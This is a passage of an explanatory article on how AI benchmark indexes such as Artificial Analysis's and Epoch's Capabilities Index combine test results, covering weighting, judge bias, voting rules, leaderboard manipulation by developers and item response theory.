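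Artificial Analysis limits the judges' bias towards their own model families by giving each panel one judge from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and one from Google. The comparison panel consists of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and a second panel of slightly older models checks the criteria. Artificial Analysis assigns each comparison to a single judge at random, with each judge getting a similar share, and always assigns a given criterion to the same judge.

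Using three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, reduces the effect of judges' bias toward their own company's models but doesn't remove it. Suppose every judge gives its own company's models a 60% chance of beating an equally good rival. With a single judge, those models would gain about 70 Elo points in such comparisons. With three, their own company's judge would score only a third of the comparisons, so they would win 53% overall and gain about 23 Elo points, or 0.17 index points if the same advantage applied to the whole rating. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would benefit equally, so the bias would cancel out among them, but Meta and the Chinese companies have no judge on the panel and would still be at a disadvantage. The panel also doesn't correct for a preference that all three judges share, such as one for longer documents.

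Most of the other marking by language models relies on one judge. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna marks GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, and its GPT-6 Luna helps mark FrontierCode. These four tests make up 45% of the index. The risk of favouritism is probably smaller with these tests, since the judges compare answers with a key or a list of criteria instead of choosing between answers.

### Checking the sum for one model

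The published figures for Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, allow a check of the final calculation. In his gallery, Raschka gives category scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. Since each category counts for a quarter, the total should be

(40.6 + 18.9 + 13.0 + 31.7) / 4 = 26.05.

The official score is 26.0, which the sum matches to within rounding. Raschka calculates the category scores himself from the component results. In the coding category, for example, FrontierCode counts for 60% and Terminal-Bench for 40%, because their weights in the full index are 15% and 10%. He warns that his figures may not always match the official total, mainly because he uses the live AA-Briefcase rating while Artificial Analysis uses the frozen one.

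The total also shows little about where the model is strong. Its knowledge-work score is more than three times its science score, but a model that scored 26 in every category would have the same total.

### Why nominal and effective weights differ

Suppose an index gives two tests a weight of 0.5 each. Scores on test P have a standard deviation of 20 points, scores on test Q have one of five, and the two are uncorrelated. A common definition of a component's effective weight is the share of the index's variance that it supplies:

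effective weight of component i = covariance(wᵢxᵢ, y) / variance(y).

When tests are uncorrelated, each one contributes its squared weight times its squared standard deviation to the composite's variance. P contributes 0.25 × 400 = 100 and Q contributes 0.25 × 25 = 6.25. P's effective weight is 100 / 106.25, or 94%, and Q's is 6%. To give them equal influence, the index maker would have to set the nominal weights at 0.2 for P and 0.8 for Q, or convert both to z-scores before averaging them equally.

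If models' scores on P and Q have a correlation of 0.8, the effective weights become 82% for P and 18% for Q, because Q now gets some credit for the differences between models that it shares with P.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, object that effective weights can be negative, which makes them hard to interpret as shares. They prefer to measure a component's influence by the average percentage by which the index's variance would fall if that component were held fixed. When the component and the index are linearly related, this is their squared correlation. In the correlated example, it is 98% for P and 75% for Q. These add up to more than 100% because fixing Q also narrows the likely range of P.

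Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If the variance of the publications score is seven times that of the others, publications have 49 times as much influence by their measure. Converting the scores to z-scores would remove the differences in spread, but not the effect of correlation. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and neither is correlated with publications, each is nearly three times as influential as publications even after the conversion.

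Paruolo and colleagues found similar mismatches between weight and influence in real indices. In a 2008 ranking of universities, the ratio of teachers to students had a nominal weight of 20% but only about 9% of the total influence. The 2009 Human Development Index gave its four components weights from 11% to 33%, but all four had about equal influence because they were strongly correlated. They call weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic".

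Adjusting the weights often cannot fix the mismatch between a component's intended and actual influence. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that five indices would need to fix it, assuming straight-line relationships. In four of the five, at least one weight had to be negative, so a model or country would lose points for doing better on that component.

The same problem affects the comparison between Claude Opus 5.5, which led the Artificial Analysis index in October with 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weights model, with 46. The scores Artificial Analysis published when it launched version 5.0 show where much of this 12-point gap came from.

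| Component | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Effect on the index gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.75 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2 (40 hardest problems) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

These three tests have 35% of the nominal weight but account for about 8.5 points, or 70%, of the 12-point gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has another 10% of the weight. The top three models on Terminal-Bench-Science, however, scored 63%, 59% and 58%, so that test separated them by at most 0.75 index points. A component's effective weight therefore depends on which models a reader is comparing.

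Low scores can limit a component's influence on the index. October's best model scored 33% on GDP.pdf. With a weight of 5%, that score would put it only 1.65 index points ahead of a model that failed every task.

Correlated components can also cause double counting. If two tests measure nearly the same ability, that ability gets the weight of both. Terminal-Bench and Terminal-Bench-Science both require work at a command line and run on the same agent software, and together they make up 25% of the index. A model that is good at command-line work may score higher in both the coding and science categories.

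That does not necessarily mean Artificial Analysis should reduce their weights. The OECD discusses a similar case from an index of how ready businesses were for the internet. The share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but they could still measure different things that both mattered. Whether to reduce the weights depends on the purpose of the index as well as the correlation.

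### Equal shares and editorial judgement

Many index makers weight every component equally, which is simple and leaves less room for suspicion that they chose the weights to favour a particular model. Equal weights are still a choice, though, and the OECD warns that they can hide a lack of evidence about what matters. The result also depends on how the maker groups the tests. If Artificial Analysis gave its nine benchmarks equal weight, knowledge work would make up a third of the index because it contains three of them, and the other categories would make up 22% each. If it gave the categories equal weight, each knowledge work benchmark would count for less than each of the other benchmarks.

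Artificial Analysis uses editorial judgement to weight the tests within its equal categories. It publishes its aims, such as realistic tasks and protection against gaming, but these don't show why a test should get 15% rather than 10%. The aims can also change. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis cut the general category to 18% to make room for more agent tasks. Version 5.0 returned to four equal categories, although many of the tests outside knowledge work now involve agents too.

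Artificial Analysis gives more weight to private tests to prevent gaming. This is a sensible judgement about the quality of the evidence, but the extra weight also goes to the abilities that Artificial Analysis has chosen to test privately, whether or not they matter more to users. Two of the private tests, AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, are Artificial Analysis's own, and together they make up 30% of the index.

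Index makers could make these judgements more systematic by using budget allocation, in which several experts each distribute a fixed number of points among the components, giving more to those they consider important. The OECD says this works best with no more than 10 to 12 components, and the Artificial Analysis index has 10.

Experts who set the weights may misunderstand what they are deciding. In a weighted mean, the weights determine how many points on one benchmark make up for a point lost on another. If FrontierCode has a weight of 15% and GDP.pdf has 5%, one extra point on FrontierCode makes up for three lost on GDP.pdf. An expert could consider coding three times as important as reading long documents and still reject that trade.

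### Weights based on jobs

Artificial Analysis also publishes six indexes for particular professions or fields. It weights them by how often real work requires each ability, using a classification of work activities similar to O*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks in each occupation. The table compares these weights, in per cent, with those of the main index.

| Component | Main index | Finance | Strategy and operations | Legal | Healthcare | Engineering | Economics |
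|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15 | 30 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 15 | 30 |
| AA-Omniscience knowledge* | 10 | 25 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5 | 10 | 35 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| GDP.pdf | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| MLCR-AA (medical records) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
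| Coding tests | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Science tests | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

*All subjects in the main index, and relevant subjects in the others.

Half of the main index comes from coding and science tests that have no weight in five of the six fields. The finance index is therefore likely to be more relevant to someone choosing a model for an accounting firm. Its weights are also based on something other than the index maker's preferences, as are those of the Vals Index, which uses shares of GDP.

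Artificial Analysis has to decide which test represents each activity, and some tests match their activities only loosely. The healthcare index uses AA-Briefcase, which is built around four simulated business projects, to represent work with patient records and pharmacies, and the legal index uses it to represent case management. HLE-Diamond's academic questions represent company valuation, statutory interpretation and clinical reasoning. Artificial Analysis also runs a 120-task version of Harvey's legal benchmark and two tests of health conversations, but leaves them out of the legal and healthcare indexes.

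The weights also change when the tests do. In an August 2026 version of the finance index, Artificial Analysis gave business knowledge a weight of 30% and reasoning 20%. Those weights are now 25% and 15%, and AutomationBench-AA, which joined the main index in September, has 10%. Accountants' work is unlikely to have changed enough in a few months to explain the new weights.

How often a task comes up is also an imperfect guide to its importance. A doctor may rarely need to check an unusual drug interaction, but a mistake could be fatal. Avoiding invented facts, including drug doses, counts for 10% of the healthcare index and 15% of the finance index, though a hospital might reasonably want the healthcare weight to be the higher of the two.

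Changing the weights doesn't necessarily change the winner. Claude Fable 5 came first in all six indexes when Artificial Analysis launched them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. It may have been the best model for every field, but the indexes also share many tests, so a model that does well on AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience has an advantage in all six.

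## Means, win rates and majority rules, and how easily each is manipulated

The weighted mean is the most common aggregation rule, but index makers can also borrow rules from elections. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat each test as a voter and each model as a candidate, so a test's results become a ballot that ranks the models from best to worst. They call a rule cardinal if it uses the scores themselves, and ordinal if it uses only each test's ranking of the models.

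The table shows an invented example with three models and five equally weighted tests.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Mean | Median | Mean win rate, A and B only | Mean win rate, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 72 | 74 | 50 | 52 | 63.6 | 70 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 68 | 70 | 71 | 60 | 62 | 66.2 | 68 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60 | 55 | 56 | 58.2 | 60 | – | 0.2 |

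The arithmetic mean ranks B first because B leads A by ten points on each of the last two tests, while A leads B by only two or three points on each of the first three.

The median is a model's middle score, and A has the highest. It doesn't depend on how far the other scores are above or below it, so A's median would still be 70 if A scored zero on tests 4 and 5. This means one extreme result can't distort the ranking, but the median can also hide a serious weakness.

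Mean win rate counts only how many rivals a model beats on each test. With all three models in the table, A beats both rivals on three tests and neither on the other two, so it wins six of its ten comparisons.

The related Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda described in 1781, gives the best of n models on each test n − 1 points, the next n − 2, and the last none. A has six points, B seven and C two. Dividing these totals by ten gives the mean win rates, and the two rules always produce the same ranking if no models tie on any test. MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into numbers for uses such as search, ranks models by Borda count directly, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026).

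Pairwise majority compares two models at a time and ranks the one that does better on more tests above the other. A beats B on three of five tests, and also beats C on three. A model that beats every rival is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied such votes in 1785.

### How another model can change the order

Suppose model A leads model B by 0.6 to 0.4 on mean win rate across five tests, and then model C joins the leaderboard. B beats C on all five tests, but A beats C on only three, so B moves ahead of A by 0.7 to 0.6 even though neither model's scores have changed.

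The same thing can happen on real leaderboards. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* found that removing a low-ranked model from HELM could change which model came first. Developers could exploit this. If C were a weaker version of B, B's developer could move B into first place just by submitting C.

Adding C has no effect on the means or medians of A and B, as long as the normalisation doesn't depend on which models are present. It doesn't affect the majority comparison between them either. But majorities have a problem of their own, because they can form a cycle. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, nine tests rank three models, here called X, Y and Z:

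- four tests rank them X, Y, Z
- three tests rank them Y, Z, X
- two tests rank them Z, X, Y.

X beats Y by six tests to three, Y beats Z by seven to two, and Z beats X by five to four. Whichever model the leaderboard puts first, another model beats it on most tests. Mean win rate still gives a ranking, with X and Y tied for first and Z third. Zhang and Hardt then add a fourth model that does worse than Y on every test, which breaks the tie in Y's favour.

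### What Arrow's theorem implies

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no system for combining ranked ballots can have all of a short list of desirable properties. Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for ordinal leaderboards with at least three tests and three models. No rule can meet all four of these conditions:

- **Non-dictatorship:** no single test always decides the order.
- **Pareto efficiency:** a model that beats another on every test ranks above it overall.
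- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of two models depends only on how each test orders those two.
- **Universality:** the rule produces a ranking for every possible combination of test results.

Mean win rate fails the third condition, as the example with C shows. Pairwise majority meets the first three but fails the fourth, because it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking.

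The theorem doesn't cover the mean, because the mean uses the size of each score as well as the order. But the mean still depends on each test's scale, and a test with by far the widest spread of scores can nearly determine the overall ranking by itself. Zhang and Hardt add that the mean gives more credit for progress on tests where progress is easy.

The theorem shows that for any ordinal rule, some possible set of results will cause problems. Those results may not occur in practice, so ordinal rankings need not be arbitrary on real data. Gordienko and colleagues found a Condorcet winner in each of the two large sets of results they checked.

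Cycles cannot occur when results are single-peaked, meaning that the models can be arranged in a line so that, on every test, models rank lower the further they are on either side from the one that ranks first. The line might run from the models strongest in mathematics to those strongest in the humanities. Of any three models, the middle one is then never last on a test, whereas in the cycle above each of the three is last on some tests. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), an earlier paper by Gordienko and three colleagues, examines when a rule can meet all of Arrow's conditions except universality. It reports a single-peaked structure in HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects.

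### Diverse tests and stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt devised a way to measure how unstable a particular leaderboard is, which Arrow's theorem doesn't show. They look for changes that should make no difference and record how far the ranking can move. For ordinal leaderboards, they start with the top 20% of models and see how the order of those models shifts as weaker ones are added.

Replacing some of the answers in a test's answer key with random ones reduces the test's influence on a cardinal leaderboard, which ranks models by mean score. If half the answers on a four-option test become random, a model that scored 90% can expect 57.5%, and one that scored 70% can expect 47.5%. Their order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10, so the test has half as much influence on the mean.

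They also measure diversity, meaning how much the tests disagree about the order of the models. With n tests and m models, the formula is

diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m)).

Each model's rank total is the sum of its ranks over all the tests, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Diversity is 0 if every test ranks the models in the same order and 1 if the tests show no overall agreement. In the example with A, B and C, the rank totals are 9, 8 and 13, S is 14 and diversity is 0.72.

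Zhang and Hardt applied both measures to seven cardinal benchmarks and 11 ordinal ones, including versions of HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The more diverse a benchmark's tests were, the more its ranking could change. No benchmark did better on the two measures than a simple mixture of two useless benchmarks, one that repeats a single test and is perfectly stable, and one that ranks models at random.

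Some trade-off makes sense, because if every test ranks the models the same way, changing how much each test counts can't change the order. A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that a leaderboard is good, since its tests may duplicate each other. Diversity isn't always good either, because the formula counts both random noise and real differences in ability as disagreement. The measure of instability is close to a worst case. Zhang and Hardt search for the changes that move the ranking most, so ordinary changes would usually move it less.

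Zhang and Hardt's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has released the measures as software called *BenchBench* (2024), along with a regularly updated comparison of benchmarks. Before Zhang and Hardt's paper, *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) proposed eight voting procedures for ranking models according to what users care about. Another proposal, Kemeny consensus, picks the ranking that disagrees with the tests on the fewest pairs of models, so it produces a ranking even when majorities form a cycle.

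### Why HELM changed its rule

HELM's makers launched a smaller version of the leaderboard in December 2023. It used different metrics for different tasks, including exact matches for some questions and a measure of overlapping phrases for translation. *HELM Lite*, by Liang, Mai and colleagues, explains why they used mean win rate. It acknowledges that a plain average is easy to understand but calls averaging different metrics "dubious semantically". A win means the same thing whatever the units. It also acknowledges that a mean win rate means little in isolation because it depends on which other models are on the leaderboard.

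Stanford switched from win rates to the mean score in March 2025 with HELM Capabilities, which Mai and two colleagues launched with 22 models and five tasks. Gordienko and colleagues report two reasons for the change. A model's win rate depended on the other models in the comparison, as HELM's makers had already acknowledged, and small variations in its score on one task could affect its win rate too much.

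The second reason and the original objection to averaging both apply to HELM Long Context, a later leaderboard that also uses the mean. It has five tasks with long inputs, and Mai published results for 11 models in September 2025. On one retrieval task, GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.214, 0.215 and 0.216. With only 100 questions per task, those gaps are almost certainly noise, but mean win rate would count each one as a full win.

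All 11 models scored between 0.110 and 0.176 on the summarisation task's metric. Scores on one of the question-answering tasks ran from 0.56 to 0.88, a range nearly five times as wide. Llama 4 Scout came first in summarisation but eighth overall.

Recalculating the table with mean win rate keeps GPT-4.1 first, but Llama 4 Maverick rises from fifth to second and GPT-4.1 mini falls from second to joint fourth. The choice of rule therefore determines which of those two models ranks higher.

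### How many tests a developer would have to train on

A high rank can bring in customers, so developers have a reason to manipulate a leaderboard, for example by training a model on the test questions. Social choice theorists have long known that almost any voting rule can be manipulated when there are three or more candidates. Gordienko and colleagues therefore ask, for each rule, what is the smallest number of tests a developer must train on to bring a chosen model to first place if all other models' scores stay fixed.

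Gordienko and colleagues show that, for ordinal rules, manipulating a leaderboard by training on its tests matches a known problem called shift bribery, in which an outsider pays some voters to move one candidate up their ballots without reordering the others. Training on a test likewise moves the chosen model up and leaves its rivals in the same relative order. In their version, a voter's price is the same however far the candidate moves, so the best strategy is to move the candidate to the top of each bribed ballot.

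Because of this link, a result about elections also applies to leaderboards. Finding the cheapest set of tests is NP-hard under the Borda count, and under mean win rate when there are no ties. This means no known method solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

That result offers little protection in practice, because it concerns the hardest cases and a developer doesn't need the smallest possible set of tests. Under the Borda count, a fast method can always find a set no larger than one and a half times the minimum, plus one test. Gordienko and colleagues computed the exact minimum for thousands of models, and their whole analysis took at most two hours on a laptop.

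Under the mean, finding the minimum is easy. List the possible gains on each test from largest to smallest, and take tests from the top of the list until the gains cover the gap to the leader. With m tests, a leader who is Δ ahead on average, and possible gains G₁ ≥ G₂ ≥ …, the answer is the smallest k for which

G₁ + G₂ + … + G_k ≥ m × Δ.

The same reasoning applies to a weighted mean. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. Perfect scores on Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, two of the index's ten components, would add 9.9 and 6.3 points, enough to overtake the leader. The index's private questions are meant to prevent this kind of training.

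Gordienko and colleagues applied the method to HELM's published scores for 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and to the Open LLM Leaderboard's published scores for 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. Without training any models, they calculated the smallest number of tests on which raising a model's score to 100% would put it first. The table gives the medians for all models and for the quarter with the highest mean scores.

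| Rule | MMLU, all models | MMLU, top quarter | BIG-Bench Hard, all models | BIG-Bench Hard, top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 6.5 | 13 (54%) | 9 |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 9.5 | 12 (50%) | 10 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 18 | 12 (50%) | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 21 | 22 (92%) | 18 |

Mean win rate requires the most training in every column. The MMLU figures are imprecise because they come from only 22 models, but the difference is clear, with 95% intervals of 13 to 22 subjects under the mean and 41 to 50 under mean win rate.

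Under pairwise majority, a model that comes first on half the tests can't lose a comparison, however badly it does on the rest. No model therefore needs more than 29 of the 57 subjects or 12 of the 24 tasks, and the typical model needs exactly that many. The median has the same limits because it depends only on the better half of a model's scores.

Mean win rate has no such ceiling because it ignores the size of a victory. Under the mean, a model that jumps to 100% on a test where the leader scores 60% gets a 40-point lead on that test. Under mean win rate, it may finish only one place above the leader there. If it is 2,000 places behind on a test it hasn't trained on, that one-place lead makes almost no difference. A weak model therefore has to train on nearly every test to overtake the leader.

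This advantage shrinks for models close to the top, which also have the most to gain. On MMLU, the top quarter need a median of 21 subjects under mean win rate, less than half the figure for all models. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.49% of models could reach first place with five tasks or fewer under mean win rate, 0.33% under pairwise majority and 0.98% under the mean. The figures for mean win rate and pairwise majority are too close to rank with confidence.

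The mean also looks less fragile after adjusting for how much each model can improve. Gordienko and colleagues divide the number of tests needed by a measure of the improvement available under each rule. Mean win rate still scores highest, with 0.90 on MMLU and 0.92 on BIG-Bench Hard, and the mean comes second on both, with 0.57 and 0.81. Part of the mean's weakness in the table comes from a few tests on which models have a lot to gain.

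### Assumptions and other criteria

The calculation favors the developer by assuming that training on a test always produces a perfect score, that it never makes the model worse at anything else, and that rivals don't respond. In reality, training on leaked questions may raise a score only partly and may harm performance on other tasks.

The table is based on the assumption that training on one test has no effect on scores on the others. But practice on some of MMLU's multiple-choice subjects might well help with the rest, in which case the developer would need to train on fewer subjects than the table shows. The comparison between rules is therefore more useful than the exact counts.

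Gordienko and colleagues argue that index makers should treat resistance to manipulation as a central criterion when they choose a rule, but they accept that there is a trade-off. Mean win rate resists manipulation through training on the tests partly because it ignores large gains, and those gains may be real.

The calculation also covers only one kind of manipulation. It keeps the list of competitors fixed, so it leaves out the tactic of submitting a weaker version of a model, which can raise the original's mean win rate but not its mean raw score. This would be easiest on a leaderboard that lets anyone submit models, as the Open LLM Leaderboard did.

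## Estimating one capability scale from incomplete results

Means, medians and win rates work best when every model has taken every test. Artificial Analysis can arrange that because it runs its own tests, but anyone who collects published results has to work with an incomplete table. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gathered 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 that a full table would hold.

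The gaps are systematic, because there is little point in running a 2026 model on school maths problems that it would nearly always solve, or a 2023 model on research problems that it would nearly always fail. If an index simply averaged the available scores, a new model tested only on hard problems could rank below an old one tested only on easy problems.

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by using item response theory to estimate each model's latent capability. Artificial Analysis uses the same method for its Progress Index.

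### The formula

Epoch AI's *Methodology* predicts a model's score on a benchmark with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The sigmoid function, σ, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

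On a test with a slope of 0.1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Models 10, 20 and 30 points above the difficulty should score 73%, 88% and 95%, and a model 20 points below it should score 12%. Above the difficulty, each extra ten points of capability adds less to the score than the last, because the score cannot go above 100%.

The formula makes it possible to compare models that have no test in common. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the easy test, model B scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one, and model C scores 73% on the hard one. On the capability scale, B is then 20 points above A, and C is 10 points above B, so C is 30 points above A. The formula also predicts that C will score 95% on the easy test.

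Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, looking for the values that best reproduce the scores it has. It uses no other information, such as a model's release date or the computing power used to train it.

### From published scores to an index number

Epoch runs 13 of its 59 benchmarks itself and takes 32 from other organisations' leaderboards. It uses developer-reported scores for the remaining 14, which are mostly older tests such as GSM8K and MMLU. It leaves out models from before 2023 because they have too few results.

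Like Hugging Face, Epoch AI rescales scores so that guessing earns zero. It also adjusts the maximum score to account for faulty questions. It estimates that 43% of the advanced mathematics problems in the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 have errors, so the highest achievable score is 57%. A raw score of 28.5% therefore becomes 50%.

A model enters the index only if at least four of its rescaled scores lie between 10% and 90%. Scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about capability, although Epoch keeps them for models that qualify.

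The scores alone do not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, Epoch scored each reasoning setting separately, and the upper anchor was GPT-5 at medium effort.

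Epoch changed the method in 2026. Aigazine reported that the index now gives each model a single score, using its best result on each benchmark across all its settings, such as levels of reasoning effort. The index has also grown from 39 benchmarks in late 2025 to 59.

The statistical method has changed too. Ho and colleagues used least squares, which finds the single set of values with the smallest sum of squared errors. Their error bars showed how far one model's capability could move before the fit became 5% worse, which is hard to interpret as a probability. Epoch now uses a Bayesian model, which produces thousands of plausible sets of values. An AI model's published score is its average across those sets, and the 90% interval leaves out its highest and lowest 5% of values.

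Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* says the benefits of the Bayesian model are better-justified uncertainty and direct comparison of models. With thousands of plausible sets of values, one can count how often model A scores higher than model B, which is more informative than checking whether their intervals overlap. In one set of Epoch AI estimates, for example, OpenAI's o3 scores 147.1 with an interval of 145.3 to 148.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6 with an interval of 142.6 to 147.3. The intervals overlap, but o3 could still be ahead in most of the plausible sets.

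The anchors have no intervals, because Epoch fixes their scores. Every other interval shows how uncertain a model's position is relative to theirs.

Epoch fits all the results together, so a new result for one model can slightly change the scores of others. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had it tied with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. The difference could be due to additional results for Fable 5.1, changes elsewhere in the data, or both.

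### What decides a test's influence

Nobody at Epoch assigns weights to the benchmarks. A result affects a model's estimated capability more if a small change in capability would noticeably change the score, and if scores on that benchmark contain little noise.

If p is the predicted score, one more point of capability raises it by α × p(1 − p). Epoch assumes that the random variation around the prediction has a standard deviation of 2s√(p(1 − p)), where s is the benchmark's own noise level, also estimated from the data. Dividing the rise by the noise and squaring the result gives a rough measure of influence:

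α² × p(1 − p) / (4s²).

The table applies this to the test with a slope of 0.1.

| Model's lead over the difficulty | Predicted score | Gain from one more point of capability | Influence, relative to a lead of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5 percentage points | 100% |
| 10 | 73% | 2.0 | 79% |
| 20 | 88% | 1.0 | 42% |
| 30 | 95% | 0.5 | 18% |

A saturated test therefore loses influence over the best models' scores without anyone removing it, but it still helps to place weaker models. A weighted mean, by contrast, gives a test the same nominal weight for every model.

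The slope matters even more, because the formula squares it. Epoch compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. If they were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would have about seven times as much influence on the score of a model near that difficulty. But ARC-AGI's steeper curve also flattens sooner as models improve. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. At that level, the predicted scores are 99.8% on ARC-AGI and 91% on WeirdML, so WeirdML has about five times as much influence as ARC-AGI.

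Epoch still has to judge what to include. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. Their method cannot detect this duplication because it uses each benchmark's overall score rather than the answers to individual questions, which are often unavailable. For instance, Epoch counts FrontierMath's Tier 4 separately from Tiers 1 to 3, which gives advanced mathematics more influence than a single combined entry would.

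### How well the method works

Ho and colleagues compared the scores their statistical model predicted with the actual ones using R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain. R² averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Because the statistical model was fitted to these same scores, the figures show how well one number per AI model summarises known results, and are weaker evidence of how well it would predict new ones.

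A better test used data from METR, an organisation that measures how well AI models work on their own. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans if the model succeeds at it half the time. Ho and colleagues took about 60% of the models with a known time horizon and fitted a straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon. When they checked the line on the remaining models, R² was 0.85. Scores on GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath alone gave 0.97, higher than the combined scale, but this was based on only about ten models.

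Nobody could repeat that test as cleanly with the current index, because Epoch has since added METR's time horizons to its list of benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the method could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. When they simulated a doubling of the pace, the method usually detected it within two to three months. But it also falsely reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations without one, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. On real data, it estimated that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in about April 2024, just under the threshold of 2 that they had set for an acceleration.

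Google DeepMind funded this research and has a stake in the results, because the index ranks Google's models against competitors'. The formula has no weights for a sponsor to adjust, and Epoch publishes its code, so outsiders can check the calculation and see how the ranking changes with different benchmarks.

Claims about the speed of progress, unlike rankings, require a point to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI estimates that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with six a year for models without reasoning training. According to Epoch, a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property. The size of a step on Epoch's scale depends on the assumptions of the statistical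 model. The same is true of IQ, and Lewis doubts that going from 85 to 100 is the same improvement as going from 115 to 130.

This is a serious objection to some uses of the index. Stretching the upper part of the scale would keep every model in the same order but make recent progress look faster. The 14-to-six comparison therefore depends on the sigmoid reasonably describing how scores rise with capability, while ranking one model above another depends on it much less.

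### One ability or several

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others; otherwise the index would make little sense. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests (1 means both tests rank the models in the same order). The correlation was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories.

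Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI acknowledges, so test results that include both will tend to correlate. Two tests could be highly correlated overall and still rank today's leading models differently.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for further dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variation between models. The top component explained about half the variation. Its largest weights were all positive and similar in size, so it resembles a general capability.

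The next component was much smaller, and only slightly larger than chance would produce. It had positive weights for tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. It was called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and agents, and its models were good at those but not exceptional at mathematics.

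Many scores were missing from this analysis too, so Epoch estimated them from the five most similar models. This probably makes the data look more orderly than they are, because it assumes that models alike on some tests are alike on the others.

Epoch describes two possible explanations for a general dimension, "deep" and "contingent". The deep explanation is that one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. Under the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, though Epoch treats Claudiness as modest evidence for the contingent view.

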